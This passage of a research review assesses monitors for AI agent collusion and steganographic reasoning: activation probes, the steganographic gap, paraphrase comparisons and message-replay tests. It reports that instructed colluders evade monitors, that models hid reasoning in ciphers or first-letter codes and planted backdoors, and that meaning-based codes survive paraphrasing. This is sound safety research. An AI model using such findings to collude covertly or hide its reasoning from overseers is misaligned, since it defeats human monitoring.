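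At strict thresholds, the probes seem to do much worse on the Transfer tasks than their AUROCs suggest. Rose and colleagues report a best recall of 38% at a 1% false-alarm rate for Llama. Mohsin and Rahman reran the published code on the released activations and found a recall of only 17% to 23%, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85. They pooled the different kinds of task, so a single threshold applied to all of them. An AUROC averaged over separate tasks doesn't reflect shifts in scores from one task to the next. Neither recall figure is precise, because the pooled set has at most 36 honest runs, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms.

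In all of these tests, the colluders were told to collude. Rose and colleagues also tested agents that had no such instructions. Pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a bug limited the length of their messages, so neither could do so properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by approving work it couldn't check. Probes from the committees had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73 in this setting, and three of the five rules did no better than chance. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of the approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to episodes from the study that introduced this setting and got an AUROC of 0.50. A word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents had discussed the arrangement openly.

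### What the probes detect

A probe trained on colluders with secret instructions and honest agents without them can succeed by detecting the instructions. Rose and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest version of this by varying the wording between scenarios and giving all four agents the same final request. But the secret instructions still appeared earlier in the colluders' context, where they could influence the activations.

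Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instructions and refused to follow them. Probes trained with the published recipe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Another published detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

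A probe trained on data that included refusers and other innocent look-alikes separated colluders from refusers perfectly. This same probe caught 86% of attempts in the committee test described at the start. But a refuser's prompt contained one additional sentence, stating that the agent had decided not to take part, and the probe could have been responding to that. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the context and scored the same public messages again.

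| AUROC, colluders against refusers | Instructions in context | Instructions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, committees | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-14B, code review | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B, committees | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, committees | 1.00 | 0.80 |

They trained and tested a probe within each setting, so the table shows the same weakness in three models but not whether a probe trained on one would work on another. Part of the drop could come from the edit, since the probe had never been trained on colluders without instructions in their context. But the edit evidently left some of the signal intact, because a second probe, trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen freely whether to join, fell only from 0.93 to 0.73.

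Other results also suggest the instructions account for most of the score. Some agents received them but made no private deal and didn't vote for the colluders' option. The look-alike probe still flagged 59% of those cases, compared with 90% when the colluders acted. During live discussions, it usually raised an alarm in the round when the instructions arrived.

Given this, the blackjack probes were probably responding more to the players' secret role than to the encoding of a message. The researchers told the players outright in their prompts that they belonged to a secret card-counting team, and recorded the activations with those prompts in context. The codes also often worked badly. In nine of the 20 games, the correlation between the partner's bets and the card count was 0.5 or less, and in one it was −0.88. The probes' perfect AUROC means that they ranked even those games above every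 honest one. Testing the probes on blackjack players who receive the code but refuse to use it would check this explanation directly.

A probe that detects instructions adds little for an operator who can read every prompt. It is more useful when an agent gets instructions the operator doesn't see, such as in a retrieved document, or when there are no instructions because the agent acquired its goal in training. Mohsin and Rahman tested the second case by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on colluders' replies with the instructions removed, then giving every agent an ordinary honest prompt. In a pilot, the fine-tuned agents voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time. The look-alike probe separated them from agents fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995, and 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for that option in public.

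This is the most encouraging result for catching a code learned in training, because the prompt would reveal nothing in either case. It isn't conclusive, since the probe may have detected some other feature of the colluders' replies, such as their tone, and the agents had learned a goal rather than a code.

Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probes as responding mostly to an active collusive goal that the agent hasn't refused. When they erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations, collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%, while erasing a random direction did not cause a similar drop. Adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude.

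### Changes of task, wording, prompt and weights

Researchers have tested collusion probes under some changes of source. For other changes, they have tested only probes for different concepts, such as harmful requests or true statements. The table covers tests in which researchers reused the old source's probe without retraining it, including tests in which they adjusted it without new labels.

| What changes | Collusion probes | Probes for other concepts |
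|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes | – |
| Wording of the instructions | Yes | – |
| Prompt, with the same weights | Yes | – |
| Weights, through fine-tuning | Once, with about 100 runs per condition | Yes |
| Weights, through quantization | No | Yes |
| New version of the same model | No | Yes |
| Different model family | Once, with four positive cases | Yes |
| Temperature and truncation | No | No |

A dash means that the studies discussed here don't address the question for those probes.

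The look-alike probe kept its ranking when Mohsin and Rahman moved it between two tasks, committee votes and code review. However, the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate gave rates of 2.5% and 4.0%, so it needed recalibrating.

They wrote every instruction in five wordings and always tested on one absent from the training data. Honest agents with private instructions then scored higher than expected, so the usual calibration produced more false alarms than its target rate. Setting the threshold on another unseen wording brought the rate closer to the target, with 1.0% false alarms for a target of 1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%.

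The fine-tuning experiment included two control groups with the same honest prompts as the fine-tuned colluders. One used the original weights and the other used weights fine-tuned on honest replies. At the main benchmark's threshold, the look-alike probe flagged all of the colluding runs, but also 28% of runs with the original weights and 21% of runs with the honestly fine-tuned weights.

This experiment provides no evidence that honest fine-tuning raises false alarms. The false-alarm rate was 28% with unchanged weights and 21% after honest fine-tuning, and with about 100 runs in each group, that gap could easily be chance. The false alarms must come mainly from other differences between this experiment and the benchmark, such as the experiment's prompts, which invited some agents to talk privately without giving them any secret instructions.

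The probe trained on free choices had the opposite problem. It flagged none of the honest runs in either control group but only 14% of the colluding runs, even though it ranked individual agents well (AUROC 0.93). Prompts can lower recall in the main benchmark too. Recall fell to 71% with the warning about a monitor described earlier, and to 55% when the prompt also told colluders to evade the monitor.

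Group size also affects detection. When Rose and colleagues increased the group from four agents to eight on the Transfer tasks, the AUROC of Peak Suspicion fell from 0.84 to between 0.51 and 0.63, depending on how many agents colluded. On blackjack, the AUROC stayed at 1.00.

Probes may be more robust to changes in temperature than detectors based on surprisal, though this needs testing. A model computes its activations before sampling the next token, so temperature can affect them only through the words already in the text.

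### Moving a probe to another model

Qwen3-32B produces 5,120 numbers per layer and gpt-oss-120b produces 2,880, so a direction from one has the wrong length for the other. Even when two models produce the same number of values per layer, training doesn't assign a fixed meaning to each position, so the 17th number in one model generally has nothing to do with the 17th in the other.

In an experiment they describe as exploratory, Rose and colleagues applied detectors trained on Qwen3-32B to gpt-oss-120b agents that could share a forbidden solution on a message board. They cut the longer lists of activations down to the shorter length. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but only four agents in 1,152 runs had posted a solution. With four positive cases, guessing gives AUROCs with a standard deviation of about 0.14 around 0.5, so even 0.74 is less than two standard deviations from chance.

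Retraining on the new model is the safer choice. Rose and colleagues' method and Mohsin and Rahman's variants of it have produced working probes, at least for instructed collusion, on six models. Retraining needs only modest computing, since Mohsin and Rahman ran their entire study on two ordinary graphics cards in about 606 hours of processor time. But it also needs examples of the new model colluding. GPT-OSS-20B refused to collude, or failed to do so properly, in every attempt at three of the six kinds of Transfer task. A model that refuses in simulations provides no positive examples, and it might still collude in circumstances the simulations don't reproduce.

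An operator in that position could translate the old probe instead. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They had two models read the same 12,800 neutral texts and fitted a linear map from the new model's activations $h_B$ to the old model's $h_A$:

$$h_A\approx M h_B+b$$

If the old probe computes the score $w^\top h_A$, substituting the map gives

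$$w^\top h_A\approx w^\top(Mh_B+b)=(M^\top w)^\top h_B+w^\top b$$

$M^\top w$ is the old probe rewritten for the new model, and $w^\top b$ is a constant that only shifts the threshold. The method needs no examples of the concept from the new model.

The researchers translated probes for truthfulness and sentiment in all six directions between the three models. The translated probes scored above the chance AUROC of 0.5 by 81% to 91% as much as probes trained directly on the new model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had earlier tested a similar translation between two sizes of the Pythia model on eight classification tasks.

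Those percentages understate the loss at a strict threshold. Sadeghi and Becker also measured the separation between the two classes' scores in standard deviations, assuming the scores follow bell curves. The translated probes kept only 65% to 79% of the separation achieved by the new model's own probe. If the new model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, which is typical of their experiments, its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is about 63% under the same assumption. The translated probe's recall would be between 28% and 41%, even with a perfectly recalibrated threshold.

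A collusion probe might lose more performance when transferred between models than a probe for truthfulness or sentiment. Nearly all the text that models learn from involves truthfulness and sentiment, which could lead different models to represent them in similar ways. A code that two agents developed in training may have no counterpart in the old model. The maps also fitted the test texts less well than neutral ones, so it may be better to fit them on agents' ordinary conversations than on encyclopedia sentences.

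The probe could also stay on the old model, which would then read the new agents' prompts and messages. The old model's activations might reveal a secret instruction in the text, but they couldn't reveal a goal that exists only in the new model's weights.

### Updating a model and keeping its probe

Most model changes are smaller than a switch to another family. After fine-tuning or quantization, the activations keep the same number of dimensions and usually much of their arrangement, so an operator can keep using the same probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) examines whether the operator should do so. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four concepts, including harmful requests and personal data, but none concerned collusion. Duan counted a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop.

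| Update in Duan's tests | Share of probes with a large drop |
|---|---|
| Quantization, by method | 0.8% to 3.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 43% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | 54% |

Large drops were also more common for some concepts than for others. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal data had a large drop, compared with 8% of those that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones. In a smaller check, probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The models still represented the concepts, but along different directions, so nearly all of the loss was regret rather than the result of the new sources being harder.

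A probe's threshold can stop working even when its AUROC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of probes that detect harmful requests so that they flagged 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the model with a later public release. The table gives four of their tests, all on prompts from the same collection.

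| Update | False-alarm rate multiplied by | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, on another collection of prompts, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUROC moved by less than 0.006. The result in the last row of the table may be more dangerous in practice. False alarms almost disappeared after that update, which an operator might welcome, but the probe also missed half of the harmful requests it used to catch. Some of these updates changed the prompt format or other settings along with the weights, so the figures measure the effect of each release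 as a whole.

Shire and Kim's results look better than Duan's on AUROC, perhaps because their methods differed. Shire and Kim used the layer that worked best, averaged the activations over many tokens, and trained each probe on 3,200 examples. Duan tested six layers, including weak ones, read only the last token, and had at most 700 examples available for training. Collusion probes are more like Duan's. Rose and colleagues also read the last token, and only 36 of their committee runs with colluders passed their checks for use in training. This similarity is a reason to expect collusion probes to be fragile under fine-tuning, although nobody has measured it.

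An operator can detect a shifted threshold without new labels by storing honest examples and running them through the updated model. With 1,000 examples, only about ten lie above a 1% threshold, so counting them gives a noisy answer. Shire and Kim instead use the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the scores and estimate the false-alarm rate at threshold $\tau$ as

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

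where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. Suppose the scores had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before an update, with the threshold at 2.33. If the mean rises to 0.5, the estimate goes from 1% to 3.4%. If the standard deviation also rises to 1.2, it reaches 6.4%. In their first set of updates, this check caught 92% of the cases in which false alarms had at least doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught only 2%.

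The two studies repair different faults. Duan mapped the updated activations back to the old ones, much as Sadeghi and Becker did between model families. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, though the standard was fairly lenient: a probe had to recover half its lost AUROC or reach 0.70. In Shire and Kim's tests, however, after the same kind of linear map, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 every time. Resetting the threshold on stored honest prompts brought the average rate to within 4% of its target. An operator that realigns a probe after an update should therefore also reset its threshold.

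## Encoded reasoning when normal reasoning differs between models

Nearly every monitor described so far needs innocent text from the source model, if only to set a threshold. An operator can usually generate such text for messages between agents. Innocent reasoning traces are harder to obtain, because the model's ordinary output is itself suspected of containing encoded reasoning.

### No reference set of innocent reasoning

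Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, describe the problem as circular. To collect benign traces, an operator must already know which traces contain encoded reasoning, which is what the detector is meant to detect. If a model encodes something in every trace and the operator sets a threshold that flags 1% of them, the detector will keep flagging about 1% of the model's traces, and the operator will mistake those for false alarms.

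Borrowing traces from another model doesn't solve this, because ordinary reasoning varies substantially between models and training procedures, so a reference set from one may not fit another. Traces from an earlier version of the same model are a better candidate, but a detector that uses them might flag harmless changes from training, as a replay with the old weights would. Without correctly labelled traces from the new model, the operator can't measure the regret.

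### Odd reasoning and its causes

Without a reference set, monitors mostly look for reasoning that seems strange. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and METR have both found incomprehensible fragments such as "parted disclaim marinade" in the reasoning of OpenAI models. The answers that followed were readable. Outsiders can't easily measure how often this happens, because OpenAI doesn't give the public access to these models' reasoning traces.

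The figures for open models conflict. A 2025 paper by Jose reported that DeepSeek-R1 and two other models often wrote illegible reasoning on graduate-level science questions. A rerun of the same code on R1, described in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, produced no garbled text. The language model that graded the traces gave the old ones the same scores as before, so the change was in the traces, not the grading. The most likely cause is how the model was hosted. The garbled traces came through one hosting company, and R1 served by another company reasons readably and gets slightly more answers right. An operator who had built a reference set from the first company's copy would have concluded that gibberish was normal for R1.

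In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) compared five models from that year. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). They used difficult questions and scored only traces that led to correct answers.

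| Model | Average legibility | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These are average scores as a share of the maximum, not shares of traces. No trace scored below 2 for legibility. The judge deducted points for repetition, convoluted structure, and R1's occasional switches to Chinese. It found no unusual encodings.

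A trace can look odd because the model is confused, changes language or runs on a badly configured server. Odd text counts as encoded reasoning only if it is also useful to the model. Jose tested whether illegible text is useful to QwQ-32B by cutting off its traces where they became illegible, and accuracy fell. This suggests that the illegible text helped, but the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later. Useful gibberish may also encode nothing, since Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found in 2024 that models can use meaningless filler tokens for extra computation.

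### What language-model judges detect

Developers have good reason to monitor reasoning despite these problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that doing so can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. The monitor is usually another language model with a prompt describing what to look for.

Such judges give low scores to obviously unreadable text. Emmons and colleagues deliberately corrupted good traces, for example by translating them into an invented language or applying Rot13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% to between 0 and 50%. Replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results for the five models in the table. Emmons and colleagues present their scores as a measure of default behaviour, not a test against models that try to evade a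 monitor.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that different judge models gave inconsistent scores with the same prompt, and that the original judge penalised coherent traces for switching languages. A threshold chosen for one judge and one source model therefore may not suit another pair. A source model that often switches languages would trigger more alarms than one that never does, even if neither encodes its reasoning.

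Messages hidden in readable sentences are much harder for a judge to detect. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) asked models to answer everyday questions while hiding a series of digits in the first letters of their sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each question and answer, with no hint about the method, and flagged fewer than 12% of the encoded texts from each of three frontier models. For Claude Opus 4.5, it flagged about 1% of the texts when each hidden number was a single digit, although 97% of the numbers were correct. Recall of 1% is no better than random flagging unless the false-alarm rate is well below 1%.

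The same judge did better when the models had to solve a hidden problem inside such a text, catching them wherever they solved it with any regularity. But Karpov counted a text as caught if the model openly worked on the hidden problem, which models often did instead of hiding their work. The result therefore reflects the models' failure to hide their work more than the judge's skill. All these results also come from a single judge, and Karpov recommends testing both weaker and stronger ones.

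Models may fail at this partly because they control their own reasoning text poorly. OpenAI found that control improves somewhat with model size but declines quickly with more training after the initial stage and with longer thinking. That is reassuring about a model that decides to hide its reasoning, but less so about a code that training has made habitual, which wouldn't require deliberate control.

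### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring what a trace does instead of how it looks. If it contains encoded reasoning, it should help the model that wrote it more than it helps an equally able model that doesn't know the code. (Denamganaï's replay test for messages between agents works on a similar principle.)

The *receiver* is the model that may be able to read the code. For reasoning, this is the model that wrote the trace. The *sentinel* is a trusted model of comparable ability that can't read the code. Both get an *auditing task* $X$ with a known correct answer $Y$, such as the maths problem the trace was about. A *utility* function scores their answers, for instance 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Each model attempts the task first without the trace $Z$ and then with it, and must answer immediately, without reasoning of its own.

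Let $U(Y\mid X)$ be the highest average utility a model can reach from the task alone, and $U(Y\mid X,Z)$ the highest it can reach with the trace. The *usable information* in the trace is the difference:

$$I=U(Y\mid X,Z)-U(Y\mid X)$$

If the trace makes a model's answers worse, $I$ counts as zero, because the model could have ignored it. The steganographic gap and its normalised version are

$$\Delta=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}},\qquad \tilde\Delta=\frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

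In an invented example, a model solves 40% of a set of problems without its traces and 90% with them, while the sentinel solves 40% without them and 60% with them. The traces raise the model's accuracy by 50 points and the sentinel's by 20, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/50, or 0.6, which means the sentinel misses 60% of the benefit the model gets from the traces.

These formulas don't use a distribution of innocent traces, and the gap can reveal even a perfectly secure message. To connect the gap with the earlier theory, Anwar and colleagues consider an auditing task of telling covers from stego objects when each makes up half the texts. A receiver who can always tell gains 1/2 over guessing, while the best possible detector gains only half the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text. The normalised gap is then $1-\mathrm{TV}$, which reaches its maximum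 of 1 exactly when the two kinds of text have identical distributions.

### Experiments with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes that they planted themselves. The table gives some of their results.

| Receiver | Encoding | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, school maths | None | Same model | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, school maths | Rot13 on half the words | Same model | 0.41 |
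| Qwen2.5-14B, school maths | Rot13 on every word | Same model | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, coin puzzle | Four codewords | Trained without codewords | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, coin puzzle | Four codewords | Trained on two of the four | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, coin puzzle | Two codewords | Trained without codewords | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, loan summaries | Tone of the summary | Model before training | −1.00 |

In the maths tests, the receiver always read the plain trace, and only the sentinel read the ciphered one. The results confirm that the measure rises with the amount of encoding, but the tests didn't involve a model that can use a code.

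The coin puzzle is more realistic because training rewarded the models for avoiding the words "heads" and "tails" in their reasoning. The gaps of 0.29 and 0.70 both come from sentinels that lacked two of the receiver's codewords. The gap therefore depends on how much a sentinel can work out for itself, and counting unfamiliar words does not measure that.

The loan model had learned to write favourably about some applicants and unfavourably about others. Any capable model can read tone, and both models reached 88% accuracy on the loan decision. The summaries helped the sentinel more than the receiver, so the gap was negative and this openly readable signal didn't count as steganography.

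The result can change completely with the auditing task, so an auditor who tests only one task can miss almost everything a cipher hides. The researchers applied rot13 to every word of the maths traces but left the numbers as digits, which rot13 doesn't change. The normalised gap was only 0.01 for finding the answer, but 0.99 for noticing a planted remark that the model was being evaluated.

Adding more auditing tasks helps, but Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message affects none of them. The gap can also disappear if the audit leaves out context that the model will have in deployment. Suppose the right decision is yes or no, and the trace hides only whether that decision matches a random bit that the model will see in deployment. Without the bit, the hidden content is useless even to the model, so the gap is zero. In deployment, the model can combine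 the two to work out the right decision. A model that recognises the audit could also answer badly on purpose, which would shrink its apparent gain from the trace.

### The paraphrase comparison

Fabien Roger's 2025 study at Anthropic tests whether a model learned encoded reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards it for good results. The study uses another language model to paraphrase the trained model's traces, then fine-tunes one copy of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) on the original traces and another copy on the paraphrases. If the originals contain useful encoded reasoning and paraphrasing destroys it, the copy trained on paraphrases should perform worse.

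Roger found no encoded reasoning in Claude 3.7, which Karpov counts as weak evidence against it. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic used the method again to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6 and was the only leading developer to have published such a check. The comparison needs no reference set because both sets of traces start from the same model.

The method does need a paraphraser that removes the code and keeps the meaning. Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing by training Qwen3-30B-A3B to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries in six ways. The right decision depended on nationality, and a model that didn't know it could be right only about 70% of the time. They used two paraphrasers, one with a mild prompt adapted from Roger's and one with a prompt to disrupt every possible code. Before paraphrasing, the trained model decoded all the summaries correctly.

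| Where the signal lies | Accuracy after mild paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase | Gap on original summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Invented risk categories | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
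| Kind or harsh reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

The mild paraphraser removed only one of the six signals. The aggressive one disrupted every signal carried by format or wording, but it damaged the content of 16% of the summaries checked, for instance by relabeling annual expenses as monthly without changing the figure. Neither paraphraser removed any signal carried by the meaning, which no paraphraser could do while preserving that meaning.

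Both outcomes of the comparison are therefore ambiguous. If the two fine-tuned copies perform equally well, there may have been no code, the code may have survived paraphrasing, or the base model may have failed to learn it from the examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or only damaged some of the reasoning. Roger acknowledged that such confounders make the results hard to interpret.

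This critique comes from researchers with a rival method. They tested only the paraphrasing, on planted codes, and did not fine-tune new models on the results. Maths traces may also offer fewer ways to hide a signal in the meaning than loan summaries do. The researchers also showed that a paraphraser can do better if its training targets the gap. On the coin puzzle, such a paraphraser cut the normalised gap from 0.93 to 0.06 by making the traces readable to the sentinel, with almost no loss to the receiver, but the researchers already knew the code.

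### A sentinel that doesn't match the model

The gap doesn't require innocent traces because it rests on the assumption that the receiver and sentinel get equal value from everything that isn't hidden. Anwar and colleagues call this assumption matched public capability, and it fails in some cases in their own data.

With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B as the sentinel on school maths, traces without any cipher raised the sentinel's accuracy from 15% to 93% and the receiver's from 32% to 91%. The gap was negative because the weaker sentinel had more room to improve and gained more than the receiver.

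| Share of words in Rot13 | Gap with matched sentinel | Gap with weaker sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 points | −19.1 points |
| 20% | 2.7 points | −5.5 points |
| 30% | 8.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 23.9 points | 24.6 points |

An operator who used the weaker sentinel and waited for a positive gap would miss a cipher on a fifth of the words. Yet the weaker sentinel's gap responds more strongly to the cipher, rising by 44 points over the table compared with 25 for the matched sentinel. An operator who knew that a gap of −19 was normal could use this larger rise to detect the cipher, but finding out what is normal requires traces known to be innocent, which is the same circular problem as before.

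A weak sentinel can also cause the opposite error. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the trace is a noisy hint about a yes-or-no answer. A receiver that reads the hint properly is right 69% of the time, and a sentinel that always answers "yes" is right 50% of the time, so there is a 19-point gap even though nothing is hidden. They argue that this gap correctly shows the sentinel is unsuitable, which is fair as a matter of definition. But an operator who sees only the gap can't tell whether the sentinel is unsuitable or the trace contains a hidden code.

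Sentinels from other model families caused larger differences. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it planted a backdoor in a program. Only a secret input triggers the backdoor, and the auditing task was to recover that input from the trace. With 5,000 training examples, the receiver recovered 87% of the secret inputs.

| Sentinel | Secrets recovered (5,000 examples) | Normalised gap (5,000) | Normalised gap (6,000) |
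|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 0.65 | 1.00 |

With 5,000 examples, the same traces had a gap of 0.10 or 0.65, depending on the sentinel. With 2,000 examples, even the sign differed, with a gap of −0.11 for GPT-4.1 and 0.32 for GPT-5. GPT-5 did worse largely because it often returned an empty answer when given ciphered text. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it belongs to the receiver's model family. The cipher also left numbers unchanged, which probably helped any sentinel that gave an answer.

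With 6,000 examples, the normalised gap rose to a perfect 1.00, but the receiver recovered only 24% of the secrets, and its advantage over GPT-5 fell from 56 percentage points to 24. The reported rates are consistent with a test set of about 17 traces. An operator should look at both the normalised gap and the gap in percentage points.

Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels to distinguish hidden content from a difference in ability. A gap that persists with sufficiently capable sentinels is stronger evidence of encoding. This is sensible advice, but anyone running the most capable model available may have no equally capable sentinel. A sentinel must also attempt the task, and GPT-5's empty answers show that this can't be assumed.

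Replacing the source model can shift the gap too, even with the same sentinel. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave partial traces from 12 open models to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. They used only problems that all 12 had solved. Kimi-K2's traces helped the small models most and DeepSeek-R1's ranked third, while those of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked near the bottom. Nobody had asked any of the 12 to hide its reasoning or anything else. An operator who kept a small sentinel and switched from Kimi-K2 to GPT-OSS-120B could therefore see $I_{\text{sen}}$ fall and the gap widen even if neither model was hiding anything.

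Differences in style can have the same effect. In the loan experiment, the sentinel had learned from short summaries in bullet points, but the summaries with coded headings were long and analytical. Its accuracy was 48% on these, compared with 68% on ordinary summaries. When it rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%. This reduced the gap from 52 points to about 35, so cover-source mismatch in the sentinel accounted for about a third of the original gap.

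Fine-tuning the sentinel on the new model's traces to adapt it to that model's style could also teach it the code. In the coin puzzle, the normalised gap fell from 0.92 to 0.29 when the sentinel had learned half the codewords, even though the receiver's traces were just as heavily encoded.

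## Tests on how agents behave after a message

The steganographic gap compares how much two readers can get out of a text. When the text is a message to another agent, a monitor can instead compare what two listeners do after reading it. If the message carries a code, its exact wording should affect the behavior of only the agent that knows the code. Denamganaï turns this idea into a measure called Partner-Outsider Positive Listening.

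### Rewording a message and replaying it

The test runs after the event, on logged conversations:

1. The operator picks a turn in which one agent, the partner, acted after receiving a message from another agent, the speaker.
2. A language model rewords the message and keeps its meaning.
3. The operator replays the partner's logged prompt several times with the original message and several times with the reworded one.
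4. It does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that gets the same role and public history but none of the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.
5. It measures how far each listener's actions change.

Let $\pi_L(z)$ be the probabilities of listener $L$'s possible actions after message $z$, and let $z'_t$ be the reworded version of the message at turn $t$. The listener's sensitivity to wording is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over $T$ turns:

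$$\mathrm{PL}(L)=\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_L(z_t),\,\pi_L(z'_t)\big)$$

The final measure, the gap, is $\mathrm{PL}(\text{partner})-\mathrm{PL}(\text{outsider})$.

Replies vary even when the message stays the same, so Denamganaï replays the original message twice and subtracts the distance between those two sets of replies from the distance that rewording produces. In an invented example with five replies per set, the partner holds its price five times after the original message, but holds it once and lowers it four times after the reworded one, a distance of 0.8. In the second set of replies to the original, it holds four times and lowers once. That distance of 0.2 must be due to chance, and subtracting it leaves 0.6. If the outsider's replies shift by 0.2 after rewording and by 0.2 between the two unchanged sets, its result is 0, and the gap between partner and outsider is 0.6.

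Denamganaï tried this in the simulated market with the S-and-L rule. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The speaker's remarks were scripted so that the version of each remark beginning with S meant the same as the version beginning with L. The test covered five kinds of market, with ten markets of each kind. In one kind, the speaker used the code and also announced an intention in plain words. The announced intention agreed with the code in some hours and contradicted it in others.

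| Market | Gap (95% interval) | Markets flagged by a monitor reading all sellers |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, hours when the stated intention agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
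| Code, hours when it contradicts the code | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | Same ten markets |

The gap is between markets with a code and markets without one, and almost all of it comes from the partner. The message monitor in the last column, Claude Haiku 5.5, flagged fewer markets with the code alone than with no collusion. It reacted to the unscripted sellers, who talked openly about price floors, and never named the colluding pair. When the same model read only the speaker's messages, it missed even the openly announced plans, probably because one seller's announcement doesn't look like coordination. These results come from one model answering one question, so a better monitor might do better.

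To act, an operator would need recall at a given false-alarm rate for a single market. The gaps don't give that, because they pool 40 turns from ten markets, and one market has only nine turns that the test can use. Replaying the turns also takes compute. In the study's later markets, each turn took 46 model replies, including those for an extra check that the outsider was listening.

### Codes that the replay misses

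Denamganaï chose a first-letter code because rewording destroys it. Two sellers could instead agree that a remark about demand means "hold" and a remark about supply means "lower". Like the signals carried by meaning in the loan summaries, this code survives a faithful rewording, so the partner behaves the same way after both versions. If both listeners react only to meaning, the gap is zero whether or not the pair is using a code. Reading the messages may not help much in detecting such signals. In *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), monitors with a 5% false-alarm rate caught only 17% to 45% of the successful covert exchanges that agents devised without guidance.

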